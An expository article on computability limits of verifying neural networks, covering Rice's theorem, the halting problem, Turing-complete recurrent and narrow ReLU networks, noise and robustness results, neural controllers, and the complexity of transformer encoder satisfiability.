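# Computability limits on verifying neural networks from their parameters

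## Decidability, Rice's theorem and what a network's parameters describe

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that it behaves as required on every input it may receive, whereas testing checks only a sample. A typical requirement is that tiny changes to a photograph never change the label an image classifier gives it. Computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what algorithms can and cannot do, addresses whether an algorithm can always find either such a proof or a counterexample.

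A neural network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Together with the architecture, which specifies how those numbers combine, they determine the network's output for every possible input. Even so, there might be questions about networks that no algorithm can answer. Likewise, source code determines everything a program will do, yet logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can settle certain questions about programs. The difficulty arises when a question covers infinitely many inputs or steps, because running the network or program is then not enough to answer it.

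### How weights fix a function

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives an example small enough to work by hand. The network takes two numbers, x1 and x2. Three neurons each compute a weighted sum of them and apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0. With weights (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2). An output neuron adds the first two values and subtracts the third.

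For the input (3, 2) the neurons give 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3. For (−5, −1) they give 0, 0 and 1, and the output is −1. Both times the output is the larger of the two inputs, and considering two cases proves this for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) always equals x2. If x1 is the larger input, the remaining neuron adds x1 − x2 and the total is x1. Otherwise it adds nothing and the total is x2.

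Bollig then keeps the structure and changes the numbers. The neurons now have the weights (0.33, 0.2), (−0.1, 1.13) and (1.03, −1.03), and the output neuron multiplies their values by 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97 and adds 0.07. The input (3, 2) gives 3.049, (4, 9) gives 9.026 and (4, 93) gives 92.79. The network again seems to compute the maximum, with small errors like those training might leave. But (100, 0) gives 107.9 instead of 100, and (−10, −10) gives 0.07 instead of −10. A reader who had every weight and the first three results would still have needed to do more work to find these larger errors.

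Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers meets a given specification (a precise statement that the system is supposed to satisfy), provided the specification uses only linear inequalities, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". Both "the output is always the maximum of the inputs" and the requirement about photographs can be written this way.

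Both examples are feedforward networks, whose computation ends after the input passes once through a fixed number of layers. An iterated or recurrent network takes its previous state back as input, possibly for an unlimited number of rounds. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, sends a sequence of tokens (word fragments) through a fixed stack of layers. To write text, a language model runs that stack once for each new token and appends the token to its input, so it is feedforward for each token and iterated over a whole answer.

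### Decision problems and the halting problem

A decision problem is a family of yes/no questions, each of which can be written as a finite string of symbols. "Does this ReLU network compute the maximum?" is a decision problem, and each network is an instance of it. A decision problem is decidable if a single algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time.

Proving that no algorithm exists for a problem requires a definition of "algorithm". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently supplied definitions in the 1930s (Poonen, *Undecidable problems*, 2012), and Turing's is the one in common use. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, and the current rule determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule comes next. Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation's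 Limits* gives the example of a machine that reads a 0, replaces it with a 1, moves right and goes to rule C. A special instruction makes the machine stop. A Turing machine can carry out any program that an ordinary computer can.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Turing proved it undecidable in 1936. His proof relies on the fact that programs are text, so one program can take another as its input. If an algorithm could decide halting, a programmer could use it to write a program H that takes any program x and checks whether x stops when given its own text. H would then loop forever if x stops, and stop if x does not. When given its own text, H would stop exactly when it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so no such algorithm can exist.

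The halting problem is undecidable but semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure can confirm every "yes" answer in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". Here the procedure is to run the program and wait for it to stop. Poonen describes a program that eventually lists every halting program. In round N, it runs each of the first N programs for N steps and prints those that have stopped. No program can list all the programs that run forever, because we could then decide whether any given program halts by generating both lists and waiting to see which one it appears on.

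The same asymmetry applies to verification. A violation is often a finite event, such as a particular input leading to a particular output after some number of steps, so a long enough search will find it if it exists. The claim that no violation will ever occur means that an infinite search would find nothing.

### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice showed that nearly every question about what programs compute is undecidable, like the halting problem.

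A property of programs is extensional if it depends only on the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it returns for each input. Two programs with different code that compute the same function therefore share all their extensional properties. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem, as stated in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), says that a property of the functions that programs compute is decidable if and only if it is trivial. So for any non-trivial extensional property, no algorithm can correctly determine whether an arbitrary program has it. Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) proved the equivalent result for the sets of numbers that programs can list.

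The proof turns a decider for any such property P into a decider for halting:

1. Let E be a program that loops forever on every input, so that it never returns anything. Assume that E lacks P. If E has P, work with "not P" instead, since a decider for one becomes a decider for the other when its answers are swapped.
2. Because P is non-trivial, some program has it. Call that program Q.
3. Take any program T and any input w. Write a new program N that does the following on an input x: run T on w, throw away the result, then run Q on x and return whatever Q returns.
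4. If T stops on w, then N always gets to its second stage and computes the same function as Q, so N has P. If T never stops on w, then N never returns anything. It computes the same function as E and lacks P.
5. A decider for P, applied to N, would therefore reveal whether T stops on w. Writing N from T and w is mechanical, so the two together would decide the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

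Slides from Harvey Mudd College call the assumption about E critical. The fourth step shows why, since the argument works only if the decider can distinguish Q's function from the function that is nowhere defined.

Suppose P is the property "returns the word UNSAFE on some input". The looping program E lacks this property, and Q can be a one-line program that always returns UNSAFE. Then N returns UNSAFE if and only if T stops. If T searches for a counterexample to a conjecture about whole numbers, certifying N as safe amounts to proving the conjecture. A checker that worked for all programs could therefore settle every conjecture of this kind.

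Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, state a sharper version, in which either the halting problem or its complement translates into the question about P. So for every such property, at least one of the two answers, "yes" or "no", has no general method that confirms it whenever it is correct. In the example, that answer is "no". A search will find the word UNSAFE if it ever appears, but no general method can confirm in every case that it never does.

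The theorem is beyond dispute. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) derives it by another route, from the impossibility of deciding whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked the full derivation. People disagree about what the theorem applies to. For neural networks, the relevant part of the proof is the third step, which requires the program N to belong to the class of programs under discussion. A feedforward network of fixed size cannot run an arbitrary T for an unlimited number of steps, so the construction fails and the theorem does not apply to such networks. An iterated network with no limit on its rounds may be able to do so, and the undecidability proofs for recurrent networks rely on this ability.

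### What the theorem leaves open

Properties of the way a program works, as opposed to the function it computes, are intensional, and Rice's theorem does not cover them. Hemaspaandra and Rothe give the example of whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which can be decided by running it for seven steps. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois add two more decidable cases: whether a machine has 193 states (a state being one entry in the table of rules), and whether it uses at most 32 tape cells when it starts on a blank tape. The second is decidable even though the machine might run forever inside its 32 cells, because those cells can hold only finitely many combinations of symbols, and there are only finitely many positions and rules. A machine that stays within the 32 cells for more steps than there are combinations of symbols, position and rule must have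 repeated one, so it will loop forever without using more cells.

Intensional questions can also be undecidable. One example, from the same University of Illinois notes, is whether a machine started on the input 0011 ever writes a particular symbol on its tape. But anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute many intensional facts about it, such as the number of layers, the largest weight and the set of neurons active on a given input.

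Another way to try to avoid undecidability is to restrict the class of programs. Rice considered programs that always stop and found that this restriction does not help decide properties of the set of outputs. For example, suppose a program takes a number x, runs T on w for x steps, and returns 1 if T has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. This program stops on every input, but deciding whether it ever returns 1 is still the halting problem. Guaranteed stopping does let one find the output for any single input by running the program on it. Rice got the same negative result for primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those computed by programs in which each loop's number of iterations is fixed before the loop begins.

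Under tighter restrictions, properties of what a network computes can become decidable. A Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates with n input bits, has only 2^n possible inputs, so an algorithm can try them all. For circuits, the counterpart of Rice's theorem concerns running time. Building on work by Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan, Hemaspaandra and Rothe show that every non-trivial property of the number of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1 is hard to determine. A fast general method for determining any such property would also give fast methods for a whole class of problems that have no known fast methods. For instance, deciding whether the number is zero is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution.

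A third way around Rice's theorem is to keep the full class of programs but require less of the verifier. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that violates the specification, and complete if it settles every instance without answering "unknown". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier for all programs that is sound, complete and always finishes, but it allows a sound one that sometimes answers "unknown". The theorem does not establish how often such a verifier must answer "unknown" on the systems that people actually build.

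Rice's theorem does not rule out proving properties of particular programs, though this is easy to overlook. The opening post of an online discussion titled *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* argues that one AI system could not reliably establish any non-trivial property of another by studying its source code. One reply points to programming languages such as Coq (now called Rocq), in which every program that passes the type checker is certain to halt. Such a checker is sound but incomplete, so it rejects some programs that would halt, and users rewrite them. Another reply notes that a program consisting of the instruction "return 0" halts and that this is easy to prove.

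### One program at a time

Rice's theorem concerns a method for all programs and implies nothing about any one program. Discussions of undecidability often get this wrong, though Rice made the point himself directly after stating the theorem in plain words: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

Poonen observes that a single yes/no question can never be undecidable, because some algorithm outputs the right answer, even if nobody knows which algorithm that is. An appendix to *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, extends the argument to any finite family of questions. Twenty yes/no questions, for example, have 2^20 possible lists of answers, and a program that prints the correct list decides all twenty. For one fixed network and one fixed specification, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" is a correct decision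 procedure. It is therefore a mistake to call the safety of a particular network undecidable.

This does not help anyone who needs to know which of the two programs is right. The true answer to a single case may have no proof from the axioms one accepts. The usual axioms of mathematics are those of set theory, known as ZFC. Consider a machine that works through all possible proofs in ZFC one after another and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. Such a proof would also establish ZFC's consistency, and by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Logicians call such a statement independent of the axioms.

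These machines can be small. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page that tracks the smallest known examples, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built one with 7,910 states in 2016. By 21 October 2026 the record stood at 215, after a burst of improvements in which people used AI models to find or formalise the machines. Researchers have also determined whether each five-state machine halts, and checked the proof in Rocq. The smallest machine whose halting ZFC cannot decide therefore has between 6 and 215 states.

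A question's difficulty alone doesn't show that it is independent. One can build a machine that stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records a 120-state version by Joseph Shunia, and a table on BusyBeaverWiki lists a 95-state version from October 2026. While the hypothesis was open, nobody knew whether such a machine would ever stop. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, found together with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long in the proof language Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers a day later. The 95-state machine therefore runs forever, and the question of whether it stops had been unanswered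 but never undecidable.

Poonen explains how undecidability is connected to independence. If a problem is undecidable, then for any system of axioms that a program can list and that proves only correct answers to the problem, infinitely many instances are independent of the axioms. If every instance had a proof one way or the other, a program could decide the problem by listing all theorems until it found one that settled the given instance. If only finitely many instances lacked a proof, the program could store their answers in a table.

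So if verification is undecidable for a class of iterated networks, the class contains specific networks, with specific weights, whose compliance with the specification can be neither proved nor disproved in ZFC. When the specification has the form "this never happens", all of these networks are safe but can never be certified, because a network that violated the specification would do so in some finite run, and writing out that run would prove the violation. There is no general bound on how long it takes to find such a run.

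A property can be proved decidable without anyone being able to show which algorithm decides it. In *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, Shiraishi (2026) studies grids of quantum particles that each have d basic states, and asks whether grids of every size have a state that minimises all the local interactions at once. For each fixed d, checking one grid of a certain cutoff size settles the question for all sizes, so the property is decidable. (The spectral gap, another property of such systems, is undecidable at certain fixed values of d.) But Shiraishi also constructs an explicit system that has the property if and only if ZFC is consistent, so ZFC cannot prove that it does. These results are compatible because no algorithm computes the cutoff from d. For the d of the constructed system, ZFC cannot prove that any particular number is large enough to be the cutoff, so a correct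 algorithm exists but nobody working within ZFC can show which one it is.

The theorem about ReLU networks is more useful because Bollig gives an explicit procedure. It translates the network, layer by layer, into a formula about linear inequalities, then applies a known method for deciding such formulas.

### Steps, inputs and arithmetic

Whether a question about networks is decidable depends mostly on how many steps the network may run, which inputs the question covers, and what kind of numbers the network computes with. Whoever poses the question has to fix all three beforehand.

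An iterated network with a limit on its steps is equivalent to a feedforward network. For example, a three-layer network that runs for at most 1,000 rounds is equivalent to a 3,000-layer network, so anything an algorithm can decide about the 3,000-layer network it can also decide about the iterated one. Without a limit, the network may be able to simulate the arbitrary program T in Rice's proof.

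Whether a question is decidable depends just as much on which inputs it covers. A question about finitely many inputs needs only one run per input, if each run is sure to end. A range of real numbers contains infinitely many points, but a ReLU network divides it into finitely many pieces and is linear on each, as the maximum network does with its two cases. Inputs of unlimited length can bring the halting problem back even when every run stops, as with the program that runs T for x steps.

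Theorists often let a network compute with exact fractions or real numbers. Such a number can have any number of digits, so a single one can serve as a Turing machine's unlimited tape. Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A recurrent network whose state consists of 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible states, so a state must eventually recur, by the same argument as for the machine with 32 tape cells. Every question about which states the network can reach is therefore decidable in principle, but 2^16,000 has 4,817 digits, and no computer could count through that many states.

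## Proofs that recurrent and iterated networks cannot be verified in general

In a series of papers from 1991 to 1995, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with fixed weights can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. The network has a fixed number of neurons, but it has unlimited memory in the digits of a few activations, the numbers that neurons output. Questions about what such a network will eventually do can therefore be as hard as the halting problem.

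### How a network simulates a Turing machine

The construction first replaces the tape with two stacks, which are piles of symbols that can change only at the top. One stack holds the symbols to the left of the machine's head, with the nearest on top. The other holds the symbol under the head and everything to its right. To write a symbol and move right, the machine removes the top symbol from the right stack and adds the new symbol to the left stack.

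Each stack then becomes a single number between 0 and 1. Siegelmann and Sontag write this number in base 4, using the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The word 101 has the digits 3, 1 and 3, so it becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

The top bit of a stack with value x is ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3). For x = 55/64, the two terms are 23/16 and 7/16, and their difference is 1, the first bit of 101. If the top bit is 0, x lies between 1/4 and 1/2 and both terms are 0. To remove the top bit b, the network computes 4x − 2b − 1, which here gives 7/16 = 1/4 + 3/16, the code for the remaining word, 01. To add a bit b on top, the network computes the inverse, (x + 2b + 1)/4.

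*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary binary would not work. First, two different tapes can have the same code, because 0.0111... equals 0.1 in binary, just as 0.999... equals 1 in decimal. Second, reading the first bit would require the output to jump from 0 to 1 at 1/2, which is impossible for a ReLU network because it computes a continuous function. The binary numbers 0.01111 and 0.1, for example, have different first bits but are only 1/32 apart, and longer words come closer still. With the digits 1 and 3, no code lies between 1/2 and 3/4, so the formula for the top bit can rise gradually from 0 to 1 in that gap.

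The rest of the network keeps track of the machine's state and applies its rules. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) presents software that generates the weights for any given machine without training. Each state has its own neuron. For each combination of state and symbol, a detector neuron computes ReLU(s + a − 1), where s is 1 if the state matches and a is 1 if the symbol matches. Its output is 1 only if both match.

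The active detector can then select each stack's new value from several candidates that the network has computed, such as the stack with its top bit removed or with a new bit added. Each candidate y lies between 0 and 1, so ReLU(y + d − 1) equals y if the detector's output d is 1 and 0 if d is 0. The sum of these terms is the value specified by the machine's rule.

Siegelmann and Sontag need 10m + 30 neurons to simulate a machine with m states, according to *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). They can also make one neuron output 0 until the machine first reaches an accepting state, and 1 at that moment. Their activation function clips values to the range from 0 to 1, which two ReLU neurons can also do, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is the clipped value of z.

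Deciding whether that neuron will ever output 1 is the halting problem in another form, so no algorithm can do it for all such networks, even given every weight and the exact starting state. A universal Turing machine, which runs any program written on its tape, yields a single network with fixed weights for which no algorithm can answer the question for every starting state. This is possible because there are infinitely many starting states. For any one of them, the question has a single yes/no answer and is therefore decidable.

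### Rice's theorem for recurrent networks

In *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) prove that every non-trivial extensional property of recurrent networks is undecidable. The result's relevance to real networks depends on how they define a recurrent network.

The proof defines an "RNN machine" as a program with an endless row of registers, each of which is empty or holds a whole number. Four of its instructions come from a standard model of a computer: halt, set a register to zero, add one, and subtract one. The last two can also jump to another instruction. Three more instructions work on vectors of fractions by adding two vectors, multiplying a vector by a matrix, or applying ReLU. The proof translates RNN machines into Turing machines and back, then applies the ordinary form of Rice's theorem.

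The proof translates Turing machines using only the four ordinary instructions, so it would still work without the neural ones. The theorem is correct, but the undecidability comes from the general-purpose computer included in the definition. Siegelmann and Sontag's construction is needed to show that networks that only repeat one fixed update are just as hard to verify.

One of Dantsin and Wolpert's examples is robustness, which they define as continuity of the function a machine computes: the change in output can be kept below any positive bound by making the change to a given input small enough. They suggest several ways to measure a change, including the largest change to any vector in the input sequence and the share of the sequence affected by deletions and insertions. Another example is clustering. A network with finitely many possible outputs sorts its inputs into groups, and the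 clustering property is that inputs in the same group are closer to each other than to those in other groups, by some numerical standard. Both properties depend only on the function computed, so both are undecidable for RNN machines.

The robustness example depends heavily on how robustness is defined. Under this definition, every ReLU network that runs for a fixed number of steps on fixed-length inputs is robust, because it computes a continuous function. An RNN machine can fail to be robust because it has conditional jumps. For an ordinary network, it is more useful to ask whether changes up to a stated size can alter the output by more than a stated amount. Dantsin and Wolpert note that their theorem does not rule out algorithms that work on restricted classes of networks.

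### From a starting point to a region

Verifiers usually have to consider a whole region of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a photograph. Siegelmann and Sontag's simulation works only if the starting numbers are valid codes, and most points in such a region are not, because the valid codes form a fractal set with a total length of zero. If the network starts anywhere else, its behaviour is unrelated to the Turing machine's, and it might reach the target region by accident. Proving that some starting point reaches the target would therefore not show whether the machine accepts any input.

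Bournez and colleagues show that adding initial layers to turn every input into a valid code cannot work. A continuous function on a region without gaps cannot cross the gaps between codes, so these layers would have to send every input to the same code. Bournez and colleagues instead accept invalid inputs and flag them.

Their network has width 4, meaning that no layer has more than four neurons. It takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four new ones, which become its next input. The first number, x1, holds the left half of the tape. The second holds the machine's state and the right half, the third is working space, and the fourth, x4, is a validity certificate that starts at 0. Before each simulated step, the network checks the leading digit of each half of the tape with the function

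err(z) = ReLU(1 − z) + ReLU(1/2 − |z − 5/2|),

where z is four times the number that holds the digits. For z between 0 and 4, the result is 0 if the leading digit is 1 or 3, and positive if it is 0 or 2, apart from boundary values that have two expansions. The network checks the encoded state in a similar way. It then replaces x4 with the largest of its old value and the new errors, so x4 can never fall. The target region contains only points with x4 = 0.

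Bournez and colleagues work through two starting points. If x1 is 1/3, its base-4 digits are all 1. The error is err(4/3) = 0 and remains 0 after each digit is removed, so x4 stays at 0 as long as the right half is also valid. If x1 is 1/8, its base-4 digits are 0 and 2. The error is err(1/2) = 1/2, so x4 rises to at least 1/2 at the first step and the network can never enter the target region.

A starting point may still have an invalid digit at a place on the tape that the machine never reads. This does not affect the proof, because changing all the unread digits to 1 gives a valid code with the same sequence of states. Therefore, some point in the starting region reaches the target if and only if the machine accepts some input. The regions in the proof are boxes, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each number, which is the form that practical verifiers use.

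### What a limit on the number of steps changes

Bournez and colleagues use this construction to classify the problem of deciding, given a width-4 ReLU network, a starting region and a target region, whether some starting point ever reaches the target. The classification depends on the limit on the number of steps and on whether that limit is written in unary or binary. A limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 tally marks in unary but only ten digits in binary. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem statement, and a short statement can specify a huge number of steps if the limit is in binary.

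- With the limit in unary, the problem is NP-complete. It is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.
- With the limit in binary, it is NEXP-complete. The corresponding proofs can be exponentially long.
- With no limit, it is RE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest semi-decidable problems and therefore undecidable.

For the first case, the short proof is a starting point from which the network reaches the target. At each step of the run, every neuron is either active or inactive. Once these choices are fixed, the whole run is linear, and the conditions on the starting point become a list of linear inequalities. If such a list has a solution, it has one made of fractions of moderate length. Anyone can then check the proof by running the network from that point.

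The binary case is NEXP-complete, so it is known to have no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved the same for NP-complete problems. Both limited versions are still decidable.

Without a limit, the problem is undecidable even for a single starting point. If that point is a valid code, the proof doesn't need the certificate and is essentially Siegelmann and Sontag's argument in a very narrow network. The certificate matters for the versions with a limit, where the difficulty is finding a starting point.

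Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help either. Bournez and colleagues prove that, without a step limit, no algorithm can compute a network's worst-case output to within a fixed error below 1/4. To see why for a single starting point, suppose an output is 1 until the simulated machine halts and 0 from then on. Its lowest value is 0 if the machine halts and 1 if it doesn't, so a rough estimate of that value is enough to tell whether the machine halts.

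### Unlimited steps and exact numbers

The undecidability proofs assume the network can run for as long as the simulated machine does. In ordinary use, a recurrent network takes one step per input symbol and then stops, as *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out. Verification is still undecidable unless input length is also limited, because the network can ignore extra symbols and use the steps they provide to simulate the machine.

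The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Removing a symbol from a base-4 stack multiplies any error in the stored number by 4, so an error of 10^−16 grows to about 0.45 after 26 removals, which is larger than the gap of 1/4 between codes that start with 1 and codes that start with 3. One of the networks in Bates's software uses base 40 so that it can simulate each machine step in one network step. In 64-bit arithmetic it can reliably remove about nine symbols, enough to check strings of eight parentheses. In general, the number of digits must grow in proportion to the tape the machine uses. With a fixed number of bits, reachability is again decidable in principle.

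### What noise does to the simulation

Unlike rounding, noise still allows the state to be any real number. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, study networks whose state shifts randomly after each step. They require the network to answer correctly on every input with a probability that exceeds 1/2 by some fixed margin. They prove that such a network can recognise only regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise. This holds for arbitrarily small noise, as long as the noise spreads the state out smoothly, even if the network has unlimited time and arbitrary real weights.

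The loss is large, since a noisy network can check for correctly matched parentheses, the example in Bates's software, only up to some depth. Strings of matched parentheses do not form a regular language, because checking them requires counting how many parentheses are open, and that number has no upper limit. Maass and Orponen also show that for each regular language, some recurrent network recognises it without error if the noise never exceeds a certain size.

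Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, limits networks more than bounded noise does. Maass and Sontag prove that networks with Gaussian noise cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0. At every step the noise can move the network from any state to nearly any other, so information about the first symbol fades as the string gets longer.

These theorems concern what a noisy network can compute but do not provide a method for verifying one. They also assume a fixed number of activations, so they do not cover a network that writes symbols to a growing external memory.

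*Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) gives a method for deciding reachability in robust systems, even with no limit on the number of steps. Suppose each step may land anywhere within a distance ε of the exact result. A system is robust if every point that is reachable for all ε > 0 is also reachable with no error. (This differs from the robustness of an image classifier, which concerns changes to its input.) The theorem requires that the state stays inside a box and that one step stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. A ReLU network with rational weights that maps a box into itself meets both conditions.

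The algorithm runs two searches in parallel. One runs the network and stops if it reaches the target. The other covers the box with finitely many small cubes and draws an arrow from one cube to another whenever a step from the first could land in the second, with some allowance for error. If no chain of arrows leads from the start to the target, the target is unreachable. Otherwise, the search repeats with smaller cubes. One of the two searches always stops if the system is robust; if it isn't, the algorithm may run forever but never gives a wrong answer.

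Their proof also gives a test that always finishes. For a chosen ε, the test uses cubes with a radius below ε/(2L + 2). If a chain of arrows exists, errors smaller than ε can take the system from the start to the target. If none exists, the exact system never reaches the target. The test therefore always gives a usable answer to an engineer who would reject any design that errors of size ε could make unsafe. However, with L = 4 and ε = 0.01, covering a state of four numbers takes more than 60 billion cubes, and each further number in the state multiplies that by at least 500.

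Smarter methods need less memory, but the worst case remains hard. Blanc and Bournez show that if a system tolerates errors of 2^−q(n), where n is the length of the problem statement and q is a polynomial, then reachability is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Blanc (2026) proves in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that reachability for such systems can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE, which includes every problem in NP.

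The problem thus becomes decidable when every step is allowed some error, but not when the network is exact and only the answer may be approximate. The difference comes from how the simulation stores its tape. Two tapes that agree on their first m cells have codes within 4^−m of each other, so a tiny error can rewrite the distant part of the tape. If a machine halts on every input, it uses only a finite stretch of tape each time, and small enough errors cannot affect the result. Only a run that never halts can be sensitive to arbitrarily small errors.

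According to Blanc and Bournez, verification researchers have long conjectured that undecidability comes from this kind of sensitivity and never occurs in "real" systems. The theorem supports the first claim by showing that if reachability is undecidable for a system of this kind, the system is not robust. Whether undecidability occurs in real systems is an empirical question that no theorem settles, and training does not guarantee that a network is robust in this sense.

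### Neural controllers in a loop

These results matter most in practice for neural controllers. A neural controller takes in the state of a physical system, such as an aircraft's position and speed, and outputs a command. The system responds, and the cycle repeats. The controller may be an ordinary feedforward network, but it and the system it controls together form an iterated network, which engineers want to be safe for as long as it runs.

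Many tools solve an easier problem by limiting the number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which presents a verifier for neural feedback systems, includes this limit in its definition of such a system. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, explains that tools such as NNV and Verisig 2.0 cannot go beyond a finite horizon. These tools compute a set that contains every state the system could reach, and the approximation errors in this set compound from step to step. This limitation comes from the technique, so it would remain even for systems whose long-term safety is decidable.

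To prove safety for unlimited time, engineers look for an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe one, and that the system cannot leave in a single step. Checking a proposed set involves only one step of the system, which removes the source of undecidability. If linear inequalities can describe the set and the physics, Bollig's procedure for ReLU networks can do the check.

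*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses a related approach in continuous time. The method trains a controller and a second network that assigns each state a number, much like an energy. A solver then checks that this number falls at or above a minimum rate throughout a region, except in a small ball around the goal. If so, the system stays in the region forever and enters the ball in finite time. A further check covers the ball itself, and if it fails, the algorithm rejects the controller and resumes training. The solver's check is difficult near the edge of the ball, where the number barely falls.

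Another approach is VerSAILLE. As *Vancomycert* describes it, engineers first use the proof assistant KeYmaera X to show that any controller that respects certain limits keeps the system safe for unlimited time. A network verifier then only has to show that the controller respects those limits. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision-avoidance benchmarks.

No method can find an invariant for every safe system, since such a method would decide the halting problem. But Blanc and Bournez prove that in a robust system, every unreachable state has an invariant that rules it out, even if each step contains a small error. For robust systems, then, the obstacle is the computation needed to find the invariant.

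A well-designed stabilising controller also tends to bring nearby states closer together, whereas the simulation of a Turing machine has to stretch distances fourfold to read each new digit. If each step halves distances, errors of size ε at every step never add up to more than 2ε, however long the system runs. Bournez and colleagues believe that reachability within a step limit becomes easier for networks that never stretch distances, but leave the proof as an open problem.

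## Proofs about transformers and language-model agents

Questions about what a language model does can be undecidable, whether they concern a single pass through its layers or a whole answer. A single pass always ends after the last layer, so the undecidability there comes from inputs of unlimited length.

### What a transformer computes in one pass

A transformer turns each token into a vector, usually adding information about the token's position. For each position, an attention layer then compares that position's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of all positions, giving each a score. In models that write text, the layer uses only the position itself and earlier ones. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average the positions' "value" vectors. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately.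 After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the output, which is yes or no in a classifier and a score for every possible next token in a language model.

Attention can average over any number of tokens, so one set of weights defines a function on texts of every length. The decision procedure for feedforward ReLU networks therefore doesn't carry over to transformers. Bollig remarks that researchers have so far done little work on verifying transformers.

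In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study encoders, which process the whole input in one pass and generate no text. They ask whether any input makes a given encoder answer "yes". Many practical questions have this form. For example, verifying that an encoder accepts a text only if a permitted value follows each keyword from a certain list means deciding whether it accepts any text that breaks this rule.

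In the idealised model that theorists commonly use, no algorithm can decide whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one input. The proof relies on tiling puzzles, in which the edges of neighbouring tiles must match. Such puzzles can be undecidable because each row of tiles can record one moment in the run of a Turing machine. A tiling can be written row by row as a string. The encoder only has to check that every tile in the string matches its neighbours, not run the machine itself. Attention can do this check in one pass if it can locate the neighbouring tile in the previous row. The encoder accepts some string if and only if the puzzle has a solution. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits used to store each number grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

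Limiting the input's length makes the problem decidable. It is then NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. Bournez and colleagues found the same pattern for step limits in iterated networks.

The problem is decidable for quantised encoders, which compute with a fixed number of bits, even without a length limit. Fixed-width numbers restrict what attention can distinguish, and positional information must eventually repeat. If the positional encoding is periodic, as is common in practice, the problem is in NEXPTIME. If the encoder may use any embedding, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so every correct algorithm takes more than polynomial time on some encoders.

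### Counters and equations

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers with unique-hard attention, in which each position copies the vector of the single highest-scoring position and a fixed rule breaks ties. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same strings. EXPSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Both results hold even if the transformers compute with a fixed number of bits.

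The problems are so hard because a small transformer can check an exponentially long count. Bergsträßer and colleagues give the example of strings of 16 blocks labeled 0000 to 1111 and separated by # signs. At each #, attention finds the previous # and the network checks that the label has gone up by one. With N-bit labels, the string must have 2^N blocks, but the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N.

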